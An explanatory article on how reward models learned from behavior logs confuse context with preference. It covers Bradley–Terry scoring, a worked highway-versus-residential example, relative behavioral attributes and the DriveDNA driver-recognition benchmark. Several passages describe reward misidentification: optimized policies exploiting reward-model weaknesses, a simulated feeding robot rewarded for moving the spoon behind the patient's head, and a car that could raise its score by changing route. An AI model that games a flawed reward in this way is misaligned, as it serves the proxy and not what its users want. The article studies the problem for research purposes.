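# When a reward model mistakes context for preference: confounded attributes in behavior logs

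## How preferences are learned from recorded behavior, and what confounding means

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do or choose. Much of the data comes from behavior logs, which are records of what people or machines did in ordinary use, such as car trips, ship voyages, or conversations with a chatbot. These logs are cheap to collect and realistic, but the behavior they record depends on people's circumstances as well as what they wanted. A model trained on them may therefore mistake the effects of circumstances for preferences.

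Suppose the owner of a self-driving car wants it to drive less aggressively. Aggressiveness is a behavioral attribute, meaning a nameable quality of how someone does something, present to a greater or lesser degree. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) proposed that users adjust machines by asking for more or less of such a quality, for example softness of movement. Their experiments used synthetic data, but they named public driving logs as a possible source. Suppose engineers train a model of aggressiveness on logs from highways and residential streets. Highway traffic is faster, with more lane changes, and labelers mostly rate the highway clips as more aggressive. A model can fit those labels well by detecting highways. If the owner then asks for less aggression, the car might avoid highways, or crawl along them, and still follow the car ahead too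 closely.

Road type here is part of the context, the setting in which the behavior took place. Real logs have the same structure. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) warn in *DriveDNA* that in everyday driving data, a model may seem to recognize the driver when it is recognizing the car or the road.

### Copying actions, inferring rewards, comparing pairs

The simplest way to learn from a log is to copy the behavior it records. Behavioral cloning trains a model to predict the action an expert took from what the expert could observe at that moment, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. The trained model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Cloning doesn't require knowing why the driver braked or assuming that braking was wise. For the same reason, it provides no score for judging an action that nobody in the log took.

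Inverse reinforcement learning supplies such a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. The inverse method starts from the recorded actions and fits a reward function under which those actions would have been good choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published real-world application. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

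The attraction of a reward is that it might carry over to situations outside the log. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same log equally well. Take any reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s, and assign an arbitrary number h(s) to every situation. Then define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight of the next period's reward relative to this one's. The formula adds an amount on arrival in a situation and takes it away on departure, so the best course of action stays the same as long as actions have the same consequences. If the consequences change, for instance because a bridge closes, the best route under r can differ from the best route under r′. High predictive accuracy does not show which of the two is right. A model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of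 the routes in a holdout sample, which is good evidence about the routes they take but weaker evidence about what they value.

Variety in the data can help here. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences determines its reward up to a constant. But differences in context become a hazard when they correlate with the quality the model is supposed to measure.

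A third approach dispenses with the assumption that logged actions were good ones. Someone looks at two pieces of behavior, A and B, and picks one. A reward model, a learned function that scores behavior, then has to account for the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

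If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. If A scores 12 and B scores 11, the prediction is still 73 percent, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. When A is a clip of driving or walking, r(A) is the sum of the scores of its successive moments. Guan and colleagues use the same formula for attributes, but their labels record which clip shows more of the attribute instead of which clip someone prefers.

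Once the reward model exists, developers train a policy to score highly on it. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective as

maximize: average reward − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The number τ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues note that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

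Optimization can turn a modest bias in the reward model's scores into a large bias in behavior. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the reward model gives one of them one undeserved point. The optimized policy produces that response 73 percent of the time at τ = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at τ = 0.2.

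### Confounders, interventions and overlap

A confounder is a variable that influences both what an analyst observes and the label or choice recorded with it, so the two correlate even if neither causes the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both treatments work equally well, the records will show better health after the cheap ones, because severity of illness affects both the prescription and the outcome.

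For the car, a causal diagram has three nodes (road type, driving, and the label "aggressive") and three arrows:

- road type → driving
- road type → label
- driving → label

The engineers want to learn the relationship shown by the last arrow. The other two arrows connect driving to the label indirectly, through the road, and the correlation in the logs combines the direct and indirect routes. Road type is also a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't affect what people want. Deleting it from the inputs would not be enough, since the model could infer it from speed and the number of lanes.

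An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure. In the usual notation, P(pressure | reading) differs from P(pressure | do(reading)). For the car, an intervention would be to send the same driver down the same highway twice, with instructions to leave a long gap on one run and a short gap on the other. The instructions, rather than the road, now determine the gap, so the arrow from road type to driving disappears. Randomized experiments do this for whole populations. Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* that random assignment balances possible confounders across the groups being compared, including unmeasured ones.

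Behavior logs lack random assignment, so the substitute is to compare clips from the same context, such as highway clips with other highway clips. This works only if every level of the attribute occurs in every context, a condition called overlap or positivity. Formally, P(attribute level | context) must be greater than zero for every level and context. If nobody in the logs drove gently on a highway, no statistical adjustment can recover how people would have labeled gentle highway driving.

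Bulbulia separates gaps in the data that arise by chance from those that are there by nature. Gentle highway drivers may be missing from a small sample, and more data could supply them, but more data cannot show how someone takes sharp bends on a road that has none. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a methods article for anthropologists, points out that analysts can use their data to partly check overlap, but not to check the assumption that no hidden confounder remains. They can also restrict the analysis to the region where overlap holds, though it then answers a narrower question. For example, a model of aggressiveness fitted only to roads with both gentle and rough drivers applies only to those roads.

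Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. It can come from outside, as when a car company enters a country with different roads, or from the learned system itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) emphasizes the second source. After deployment, the imitator chooses the actions, so it reaches situations the expert would not have, and correlations that held in the expert's log can break.

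### Three different errors

Researchers call it "causal confusion" when a model relies on something that correlates with the true cause of an action or preference instead of on the cause itself. The term covers at least three errors, which require different fixes.

In the highway example, context influences both behavior and label. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices from the difference between two clips' scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a driving part and a road part. When both clips come from the same road, the road part cancels out, and the comparison teaches the model nothing about roads. When the clips come from different roads, the road part remains, and the model can attribute to the road a preference that was due to the driving. Comparisons of chatbot responses are partly protected from this problem because both responses answer the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der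 Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They also argue that this protection is incomplete, because a prompt seldom just adds the same amount to every answer's score. For example, the right degree of conciseness for a summary is wrong for a story. And if users write their own prompts, the same trait can shape both what they ask and which answers they like.

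Another error is to mistake an effect of the action for its cause, as when a driving model trained to imitate an expert brakes because the dashboard brake light is on. Actions leave traces in later observations, and since people tend to go on doing what they were just doing, these traces predict the next action very well. Comparing clips from the same road does not help, because the light accompanies braking on every road. Hiding the light does help, as does intervening on it, since switching it on by hand does not change how the expert drives. The boundary with the highway case is not perfectly sharp, because De Haan and colleagues formally treat the previous moment, including its observations and action, as a confounder of the present one. The distinction is still useful in practice because the misleading input here comes from the actor's own past behavior rather than the surroundings.

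Finally, two features of the behavior itself may occur together. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving closer to the mouth almost always meant moving toward the back of the head. The reward model learned the second feature and rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The spoon's position does matter to the patient, but the model used the signed difference in position where it needed the absolute distance. The remedy is not to adjust an outside setting but to add data in which the two features don't occur together, in this case clips of the spoon behind the head, labeled as bad.

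### Why a held-out test misses all three

The standard check on a learned model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches a model that has memorized its examples, but it catches none of the errors above, because a random split gives both parts the same correlations. If highways go with the label "aggressive" in 90 percent of the training clips, they do so in about 90 percent of the test clips. Likewise, the brake light accompanies braking in both parts, and the spoon comes from the front in both. Setting aside whole drivers instead of random clips makes the test harder but may not help, since the new drivers also go faster on highways. A model that uses the spurious feature therefore scores well on the test. Kaddour and colleagues call such reliance "a feature, not a bug", because a model that isn't trained to avoid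 an association would lose useful information by ignoring it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses scored for several qualities. They generated preference labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in the training data. They tested each reward model on unseen examples with the same correlation as its training data and on examples where the correlation was negative.

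| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test falls by less than two points from the top of the table to the bottom. Accuracy on the other test falls by almost seven, toward the 50 percent that guessing would achieve. Correlation in training does not explain the whole gap between the tests, since even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities scores about five points lower on the other test. Correlations like those in the middle of the table do occur in practice. Across the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63.

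Optimization makes the blind spot worse because the reward model has to score behavior that the policy itself produces during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's examples. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. In the extreme case, which Tien and colleagues named reward misidentification, a learned reward scores well on held-out data but a policy optimized for it behaves badly. To find the error beforehand, a tester needs examples in which the suspected feature and the real preference conflict, and a random sample of the log contains few or none.

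## Learning an attribute such as aggressiveness from ranked clips

Relative attributes were first used in computer vision to order photographs by how strongly they show some quality. Guan and colleagues extended the idea to behavior over time. A single image can show the length of a walking robot's step, but softness of movement appears only over several moments. They wanted to save users work. Someone who wants a household robot to walk more quietly at night knows which quality to change and in which direction. Ordinary preference learning doesn't use that knowledge, so the person has to choose between pairs of clips, often hundreds of times. With Relative Behavioral Attributes (RBA), developers teach the system the attributes once, from ranked clips, and users then only ask for more or less of each.

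The method has two versions. RBA-Global scores every clip on a common scale, while RBA-Local learns to make a small change to a single clip.

### RBA-Global: a score and a target

RBA-Global trains two networks. One of them scores how strongly a clip τ shows an attribute α, by adding up a learned function f over the clip's successive states s₁, s₂ and so on:

score(τ, α) = f(s₁, α) + f(s₂, α) + …

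A state is a snapshot of the situation, such as a camera image or the positions of a robot's joints. Developers supply rankings ("clip 1 shows more softness than clip 2"), and training fits the scores to these rankings using the Bradley–Terry formula, with score(τ, α) in place of r.

Because the score is a sum and the clips may differ in length, a clip's length can also affect its score. This could mislead the model if one kind of road tends to produce longer clips.

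The other network turns scores into a reward. Its input includes a list v of target scores, for instance −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, and it should reward behavior whose scores come close to v. This stage needs no human labels. The system draws three clips at random, takes the scores of one as the target v, and marks τ₁ as better than τ₂ if

distance(scores of τ₁, v) < distance(scores of τ₂, v) − ξ

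where ξ is a small margin that leaves near-ties unlabeled. The reward therefore inherits whatever the scores measure. If the scores partly measure the road, the reward partly pays for being on the right road.

Users never work with the scores directly. For each attribute, the system starts with the range between the lowest and highest scores in the data and shows the behavior for the midpoint. When the user asks for more or less of the attribute, the system keeps the half of the range in that direction and shows the behavior for its midpoint.

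### RBA-Local: one small change

RBA-Local does without a common scale. It starts from an anchor clip τc, an attribute α and a direction h (more or less), and learns a reward for clips that change the attribute slightly but noticeably and leave everything else alone. Developers provide pairs consisting of an anchor and a target clip τₜ that makes such a change. Training teaches the network to prefer the target to other clips τₙ, which the system draws at random from the data:

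P(τₜ preferred to τₙ | α, h, τc) = exp(R(τₜ)) / (exp(R(τₜ)) + exp(R(τₙ)))

Here R(τ) is the sum of the rewards for each state in τ, where each reward also depends on α, h and a compressed summary of the anchor.

This version can handle new attributes more easily, but it searches in small steps, and its training data is harder to collect. Guan and colleagues point out that developers must pick the pairs carefully and that people may disagree about what counts as a "minimal" change.

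A good pair for RBA-Local is also a matched comparison, with both clips from the same or closely similar contexts. Developers who generate their own clips can make such pairs at will. In a behavior log, they would have to find two drives that differ only in, say, the sharpness of a turn. Mixed logs also make the random alternatives less useful. If many of them come from other roads, the network can reject them by the road alone and learn little about the turn.

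### What the experiments tested

Guan and colleagues tried both versions on nine attributes in four simulated domains:

- a two-legged walking robot (step size, softness of movement)
- an arm lifting an object (speed, instability)
- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind)
- a snake that alternately bunches up and stretches out (width of its bends, compression, speed)

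About 200 labeled clips were enough for RBA-Global to learn two attributes at once, and RBA-Local needed about 200 pairs. The researchers then picked 20 target behaviors per domain and counted how many pieces of feedback it took to reach each one, with a limit of 500. The baseline learned a reward from choices between pairs of clips. These are the results for lane changing:

| Method | Targets reached | Average feedback when successful |
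|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95% | 3.95 |
| RBA-Global, attribute described in words | 100% | 3.05 |
| RBA-Local | 70% | 7.07 |
| RBA-Local, attribute described in words | 90% | 5.78 |
| Pairwise preferences (baseline) | 100% | 162.3 |

The counts leave out the clips that developers label beforehand, work that Guan and colleagues argue is spread over all later users. Precision was also limited, since a target counted as reached if the behavior landed in the right band, which covered roughly a fifth to a tenth of the attribute's range. With bands five to ten times narrower, RBA-Global reached 60 percent of the lane-change targets and the baseline reached 35 percent.

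Every clip in these experiments was synthetic. The researchers scripted the motions or trained simulated agents with hand-designed rewards and constraints. For the walker, they measured softness by how fast the feet moved and landed, and used that measure to simulate the human feedback. The lane changes all took place in an adapted highway simulator. Nothing in this setup linked an attribute to a type of road. The researchers could also plot the learned scores against the known strength of each attribute, which is rarely possible with real logs, and they found that the two rose together.

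The experiments therefore give little information about what would happen with real traffic recordings, such as the Waymo Open Dataset, which the researchers named as a possible source. A follow-up, *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), brought in crowd workers as judges but still used simulated behavior. The workers compared videos of robots one attribute at a time, including qualities such as "humanness" that have no obvious formula. *AlignDiff* also replaced the sum over moments with a network that processes the whole clip.

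### A worked example with two roads

Misleading correlations are an old problem in computer vision. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, warned that attribute models are prone to learning whatever correlates with the attribute in the training images. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong the effect could be in driving.

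Half the clips come from highways and half from residential streets. Drivers are assertive in 90 percent of the highway clips and 10 percent of the residential ones, and gentle in the rest. Labelers see random pairs and always rank the assertive clip above the gentle one, whatever the road, so their labels contain no errors and no bias about highways.

Now consider a model that looks only at the road and ranks highway clips higher. Among pairs with one assertive and one gentle clip, there are three possibilities:

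- In 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), the assertive clip is from the highway and the gentle one from a residential street, so the model is right.
- In 18 percent, both clips are from the same kind of road, so the model has to guess and is right half the time.
- In 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), the assertive clip is residential and the gentle one is from the highway, so the model is wrong.

The model ranks 81 + 9 = 90 percent of the pairs correctly without any information about how anyone drove. Its accuracy would fall to 50 percent if assertive driving were equally common on both roads, and to 10 percent if 10 percent of highway drivers and 90 percent of residential drivers were assertive.

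A real model would see the driving as well. If it could measure assertiveness perfectly, the road would add nothing. But short clips and imperfect sensors provide only a noisy signal x. Suppose the noise is independent of the road once the manner of driving is known. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that clip 1 is the assertive member of a mixed pair. Taking logarithms splits those odds into one score for each clip, which is the form the Bradley–Terry model requires. The best possible score is

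score = ln( P(x | assertive) / P(x | gentle) ) + ln( P(assertive | road) / P(gentle | road) )

The first term is the evidence from the driving, and the second is the log-odds of assertiveness on that road. The log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2, on the highway and about −2.2 on residential streets, so the roads differ by 2 ln 9, or about 4.4 points. When two clips show equal evidence of assertive driving, the model favors the highway clip by e^(2 ln 9), or 81 to 1.

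That is the best guess given the logged data, so neither better optimization nor more clips of the same kind would stop the score from depending on the road.

Suppose the signal is a detector that classifies the driving correctly 80 percent of the time. Its output raises or lowers a clip's score by ln 4, or about 1.4 points. A highway clip that looks gentle then scores 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8, and a residential clip that looks assertive scores −0.8. Every highway clip therefore outranks every residential clip, and the detector affects only the order of clips from the same type of road. It would need to be more than 90 percent accurate to rank an assertive-looking residential clip above a gentle-looking highway clip.

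| What the model uses | Same link as in training | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Driving only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both, weighted as above | 95.4% | 65% | 15.4% |

An engineer who tests only on a random held-out sample sees just the first column of results and chooses the model in the last row. The model that ignores the road scores 15 points lower on that sample, but it is the only one whose accuracy holds up when the mix of drivers on each road changes.

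Real data is also uneven, though perhaps less so than 90 to 10. In *StyleDrive* (2025), for example, the share of clips labeled aggressive is 10.8 percent for lane following, 32.4 percent for lane changes and zero in car parks. By the same formula, a lane change would start with odds of about 4 to 1 over lane following, and no amount of evidence could make driving in a car park count as aggressive.

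### One setting on two roads

Suppose a passenger on a residential street asks for the score of a typical highway clip, in which the driving is assertive and looks it. That clip scores 3.6, with 2.2 points from the road and 1.4 from the driving. The residential street contributes −2.2, so the driving has to supply 5.8. With a detector that can register stronger evidence than the simple one above, this means driving that is 324 times as likely to come from an assertive driver as from a gentle one, compared with 4 times on the highway. The passenger asked for ordinary highway assertiveness but gets a car that drives far more aggressively than that on a residential street. If the car can choose its route, it can raise its score more easily by turning onto the highway, which adds 4.4 points with no change in how it drives.

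RBA's back-and-forth with the user would catch some of this. A passenger who sees the car speed past parked cars will ask for less assertive driving, and after a few rounds the search may settle on something acceptable for that street. Suppose it settles on moderately assertive driving, with a score of −0.8. When the car joins the highway with the same target, the road contributes +2.2, so the driving must contribute −3.0. The car now drives in a way that is 20 times as likely to come from a gentle driver as from an assertive one. The passenger has to start adjusting again, although their taste has not changed.

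### Comparing only clips from the same road

One remedy is to show labelers only pairs from the same road, so that the road term cancels and the model has to learn from the driving. This uses less of the data, since only 18 percent of the example's pairs with one assertive and one gentle clip come from a single road. RBA-Global needed only 200 clips. In a set that size, about 10 would show gentle highway driving and 10 assertive residential driving, and every informative same-road pair would include one of those 20.

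Training on same-road pairs also has a limitation, because these pairs determine the order of clips within each road but not how a highway clip compares with a residential one. If a set of scores fits the pairs perfectly, adding 100 points to every highway clip leaves all the predictions unchanged, since both clips in any highway pair gain the same amount. A trained network will still produce some offset between roads, which will depend on its starting values and the details of training. Because RBA-Global uses the same target score on every road, this arbitrary offset would affect the passenger just as the 4.4 points did.

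Comparisons between roads can supply the missing information if developers choose the clips so that assertive driving is equally common on each road. The log-odds of assertive driving are then the same on both roads and cancel in every comparison, so the clips differ only in the evidence from the driving itself. This works only if each road has both assertive and non-assertive clips.

Another approach is to keep all the pairs and estimate the effect of context separately. *RoboArena* (2025), which ranks robot policies by human comparisons, does this for tasks. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all comparisons happen under identical conditions, but a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies can hide the difference between them. The ranking method therefore models task effects too. For driving clips, developers could fit a road term alongside a driving term and discard the road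 term afterward. But a network that takes video as input can also detect the road, so they would have to prevent the driving term from including the road's effect.

### Aggressive in general, or for this road?

Even a perfect correction doesn't settle whether the common scale should be absolute or relative to context. Driving at 60 kilometers per hour is reckless outside a school and timid on a highway. An absolute scale for "fast" would score the two drives equally, while a relative scale would score each by how far its speed is above or below what is normal for the road.

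Everyday speech has the same ambiguity. *Warm (for winter)*, a conference paper on vague language, gives the example of someone who says it is warm outside, which may mean warm compared with the whole year or only with the current season. In a later article with the same main title, Tessler and Goodman (2022) found that listeners' guesses about the intended comparison depend mainly on how often people use a category and on a preference for categories at a basic level of generality. Labelers who see a highway clip beside a residential one face a similar problem. If they are asked only which driver is more aggressive, one may compare speeds while another compares each driver with the surrounding traffic, so their answers mix two scales.

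Some dependence on context is legitimate. A one-second gap to the car ahead is more aggressive on ice than on dry asphalt, and a model with no information about the ice would get this wrong. But the road term in the worked example adds points to every highway clip, including the gentlest. For speed, this is the wrong direction, because 60 kilometers per hour should score lower on the highway than on a residential street if speed is judged relative to the road.

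In a hand-written reward, it is easy to see whether the score depends on context. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) lets users set weights for several driving qualities, none of whose definitions were learned from logs. Its aggressiveness reward adds up the size of the car's accelerations and the rate at which it turns, so a given swerve gets the same reward on any road. Its speed reward penalizes the gap between the actual and target speeds as a fraction of the target, which depends on the speed limit. The penalty for driving 10 kilometers per hour too slowly is therefore four times as large when the target is 30 as when it is 120. A learned score also either depends on context or doesn't, but nobody may have chosen this deliberately.

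A request can also refer to what the machine has just done. *TacStyle* (2026), a method for personalizing robots with a sense of touch, distinguishes absolute requests such as "close gently" from relative ones such as "more gently than before". RBA's users give relative feedback, which works without an agreed standard of gentleness as long as the setting stays the same. Once the road changes, interpreting "less than before" again requires a scale that covers both roads.

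### Driving styles learned from preferences since 2025

The recent method closest to the worked example ranks moments from different scenes against each other. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded people driving a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, drew random pairs of moments from the data, and fitted a Bradley–Terry "style value" for aggressiveness. To save labor, they used a rule to compare the moments instead of asking people. The rule gives points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 meters, it also gives points for closeness to that vehicle and for deviation from the lane line. Users then move a slider between −1 and 1 to choose a style.

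The drivers had instructions to vary their style, for instance by sometimes cutting across oncoming traffic on a left turn and sometimes waiting. That should improve overlap. But the rule counts speed the same way everywhere, so a faster road raises the label itself, which more overlap cannot fix. Liu and colleagues report as a limitation that one style value can mean full acceleration from a standing start in one place and a slow turn at an intersection in another, so drivers may need to keep moving the slider. They suggest a scoring rule that takes the type of scene into account. Their test of style alignment could not measure the problem because the system's own style model supplied both the target values and the scores for the resulting drives.

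Holding the context fixed avoids such comparisons. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned aggressive and timid rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from 118 preferences over 79 drives. All the drives were on one circuit, and the researchers compared only drives that used the same car. Training could change only two numbers, the reward for overtaking and the penalty for collisions, which made it hard for the learned reward to depend on the car or track instead. With their new training objective, the aggressive reward gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and collisions a weight near zero, while the timid reward gave overtaking zero and collisions a penalty of 2.4. The resulting agents differed as intended across all 552 cars in the game, but only on the circuit that had supplied the preferences.

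The new objective could be risky with mixed logs. Unlike the usual penalty, it levels off when the model is badly wrong about a pair, so a few mistaken labels cannot dominate training. In the two-road example, the model is most confidently wrong about pairs with an assertive residential clip and a gentle highway clip. These pairs make up 1 percent of the informative data, and the objective may discount them as mislabeled even though they are the best evidence that the model should not rely on road type.

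Other researchers judge each drive only against alternatives in the same scene. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used moments when human drivers had taken over from the automated system to find situations where style matters. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. Their reward measures how close the planned path is to the path the human took in that scene, so scores don't depend on comparing a highway with a side street. Five professional annotators also compared paths within a scene, without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the reward-trained model's path to be at least as aggressive as the original model's in 75 percent of cases, against 65 percent for a model that simply imitated the aggressive clips.

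These figures come from 199 scenes that the researchers chose because the original model had strayed from the desired style, so they are not success rates for ordinary driving. The selection also limits what "aggressive" means here, because the clips show how to pass a cyclist or a slow car assertively but give less guidance on scenes in which drivers seldom took over.

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the road constant. Its method tunes a planner by asking a passenger to choose between two driving styles, and starts from a model of how several people drove the same route. The paper tests the method in simulation.

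The definition of a style can also include context. In *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), thirty people each drove the same twenty simulated scenarios, and the researchers recorded each driver's speed relative to an expert's target speed for the situation. A language model then proposed the settings of the reward used to fine-tune the driving policy, and experts refined them. For each style instruction in each scenario, these settings included weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, a preferred speed, and safety margins. The trained policy responds directly to an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". The car's efficiency score rose by 18.8 percent from conservative to aggressive instructions, compared with 2.6 percent when the weights were fixed. The fixed weights were the same for every instruction as well as every scenario, so the comparison does not show how much of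 the gain came from adapting to context.

Every driver in that dataset was assigned every scenario, so differences between drivers cannot come from one of them having had faster roads. In ordinary logs, however, people choose their own routes, hours and cars.

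## Driving logs: separating the driver from the road and the car

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues released DriveDNA, a dataset recorded under those conditions. Its 465 drivers used a windshield-mounted device with a camera and driver-assistance software in their everyday driving, and later contributed the recordings to research. The researchers cut every stretch in which the software was driving. That left 975 hours of human driving in 115 car models, with video of the road ahead and ten readings a second of the car's motion and, often, its steering and pedals. The median driver supplied about 20 minutes of movement, while ten drivers supplied 39 percent of the total. Only 20 drivers appear in more than one model of car.

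The main test is recognition, in which a model gets a few minutes of driving by someone absent from the training data and has to pick out other drives by the same person. This differs from scoring aggressiveness, but the same confounders interfere. The answers are also easier to check, because records show whether two clips come from the same person, while ranking them by aggressiveness takes judgment.

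### Style relative to the situation

Wang and colleagues define driving style as a stable, driver-specific pattern in how a car moves under comparable conditions. They chose the car's motion over the driver's inputs because inputs are hard to compare between vehicles. For example, the same bend takes a bigger turn of the steering wheel in one car than in another.

To make "comparable conditions" concrete, they cut the drives into one-minute windows and sorted these into six scenarios. The rules apply in order, so a window gets the first label that fits:

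- stop-and-go: the car stands still for more than 10 percent of the window
- curve: for at least 5 percent of the window, the car's path bends more tightly than a circle with a radius of 100 meters
- car-following: another car is ahead for more than half the window, with a median gap under 3.5 seconds
- high-speed: the average speed is above 90 kilometers per hour
- urban: the average speed is below 54 kilometers per hour
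- free driving: everything else

Within each scenario, they ranked the windows on eight behaviors, such as hard braking and close following. A window counts as high on a behavior if it is at or above the 80th percentile for its scenario, and low if at or below the 20th. "Hard braking" in stop-and-go traffic therefore means braking harder than in most stop-and-go traffic. Reviewers watched 240 of the windows and agreed with 93 percent of the labels, excluding cases they were unsure about.

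Percentile labels remove the advantage that highway clips had in the two-road example. In every scenario, about a fifth of the windows are labeled high and about a fifth are labeled low, so the scenario alone doesn't help predict the label.

The equal shares are also an assumption. If impatient people prefer highways, a mildly impatient highway driver will be labeled average. The scenarios are broad enough that a wet street and a dry one can both be "urban". The rules also define the situation partly by how the person drives. Someone who habitually stays four seconds behind the car ahead never enters the car-following scenario, so they can't be labeled an unusually cautious follower.

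### Comparing drivers under matched conditions

The researchers split the data by driver, not by clip, with 212 drivers for training, 45 for tuning, 45 for testing, and another 53 for recognition from small samples. The reference clips and the clips to recognize always come from different drives. A model could still succeed by recognizing a new driver's car or commute, so the benchmark also includes matched comparisons.

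Wang and colleagues grouped windows that shared a scenario, a vehicle model and a speed range. For car-following, the windows also shared a range of gaps to the car ahead. From each group they drew equal numbers of pairs by the same driver on different drives and pairs by different drivers. The model has to identify which of the resulting 14,868 pairs show the same driver.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen same-driver pair higher than a randomly chosen different-driver pair. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

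| What the model uses | Ordinary test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made descriptors of the driving | .707 | .550 |
| General time-series model, no training on driving | .636 | .596 |
| Motion encoder trained to agree with video | .831 | .683 |
| Video only | .937 | .675 |
| Best encoder of the car's signals | .935 | .811 |

The descriptors are summary statistics of the car, radar and lane signals that engineers have long used to describe driving style. Under matched conditions, they do little better than a coin flip. The best encoder is a neural network trained to place windows by the same driver close together and windows by different drivers far apart. It keeps most of its advantage over guessing and scores between .78 and .83 in every scenario.

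The drops in the table probably overstate how much the models relied on context. Speed and following distance reflect a driver's style as well as the traffic. A driver who always follows at one second appears only in pairs where the other window also has a gap below 1.2 seconds, so matching removes a real difference between that driver and a cautious one. Matching on speed limits and road maps would avoid this, but the released data contain no GPS coordinates. The matched test also gives the model one-minute windows, while the ordinary test gives it five minutes of reference driving. Both problems affect every row, so the size of any one drop is less informative than the comparison between rows, which shows video losing more than twice as much as the best encoder.

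However, the score of .811 may not reflect driving style alone. To check the matching, the researchers had a vision-language model describe a frame from each window. Matched pairs had the same road type 1.68 times as often as random pairs, but the same traffic level only 1.21 times as often and the same weather only 1.07 times as often. The pairs were also matched by car model, but two Honda Civics may have different tires and sensors, and the encoder could detect these differences.

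The best test of that possibility is to compare the same driver in different cars, but only seven drivers had suitable data. AUROC averaged .750 (95 percent confidence interval .64 to .86) when the reference and test clips came from different vehicles, and .816 (.74 to .90) when they came from the same one. Some of the signal evidently persists when a driver changes cars. The intervals are wide enough that changing cars could lower AUROC substantially or not at all.

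### Video recognizes the place

A model given only video from a forward-facing camera, which does not film the driver, recognized new drivers as well as the best encoder of the car's signals. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test among people who drive the same model of car. The signal encoder's score fell from .935 to .887, presumably because it had been using differences in how vehicles accelerate and turn. The video model's score rose from .937 to .962.

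Their explanation is that two owners of the same model still drive in different places, which the video shows. That explains why there was no fall, but it explains the rise less well, since holding the vehicle constant adds no information about location. The rise may reflect a different mix of drivers in this test.

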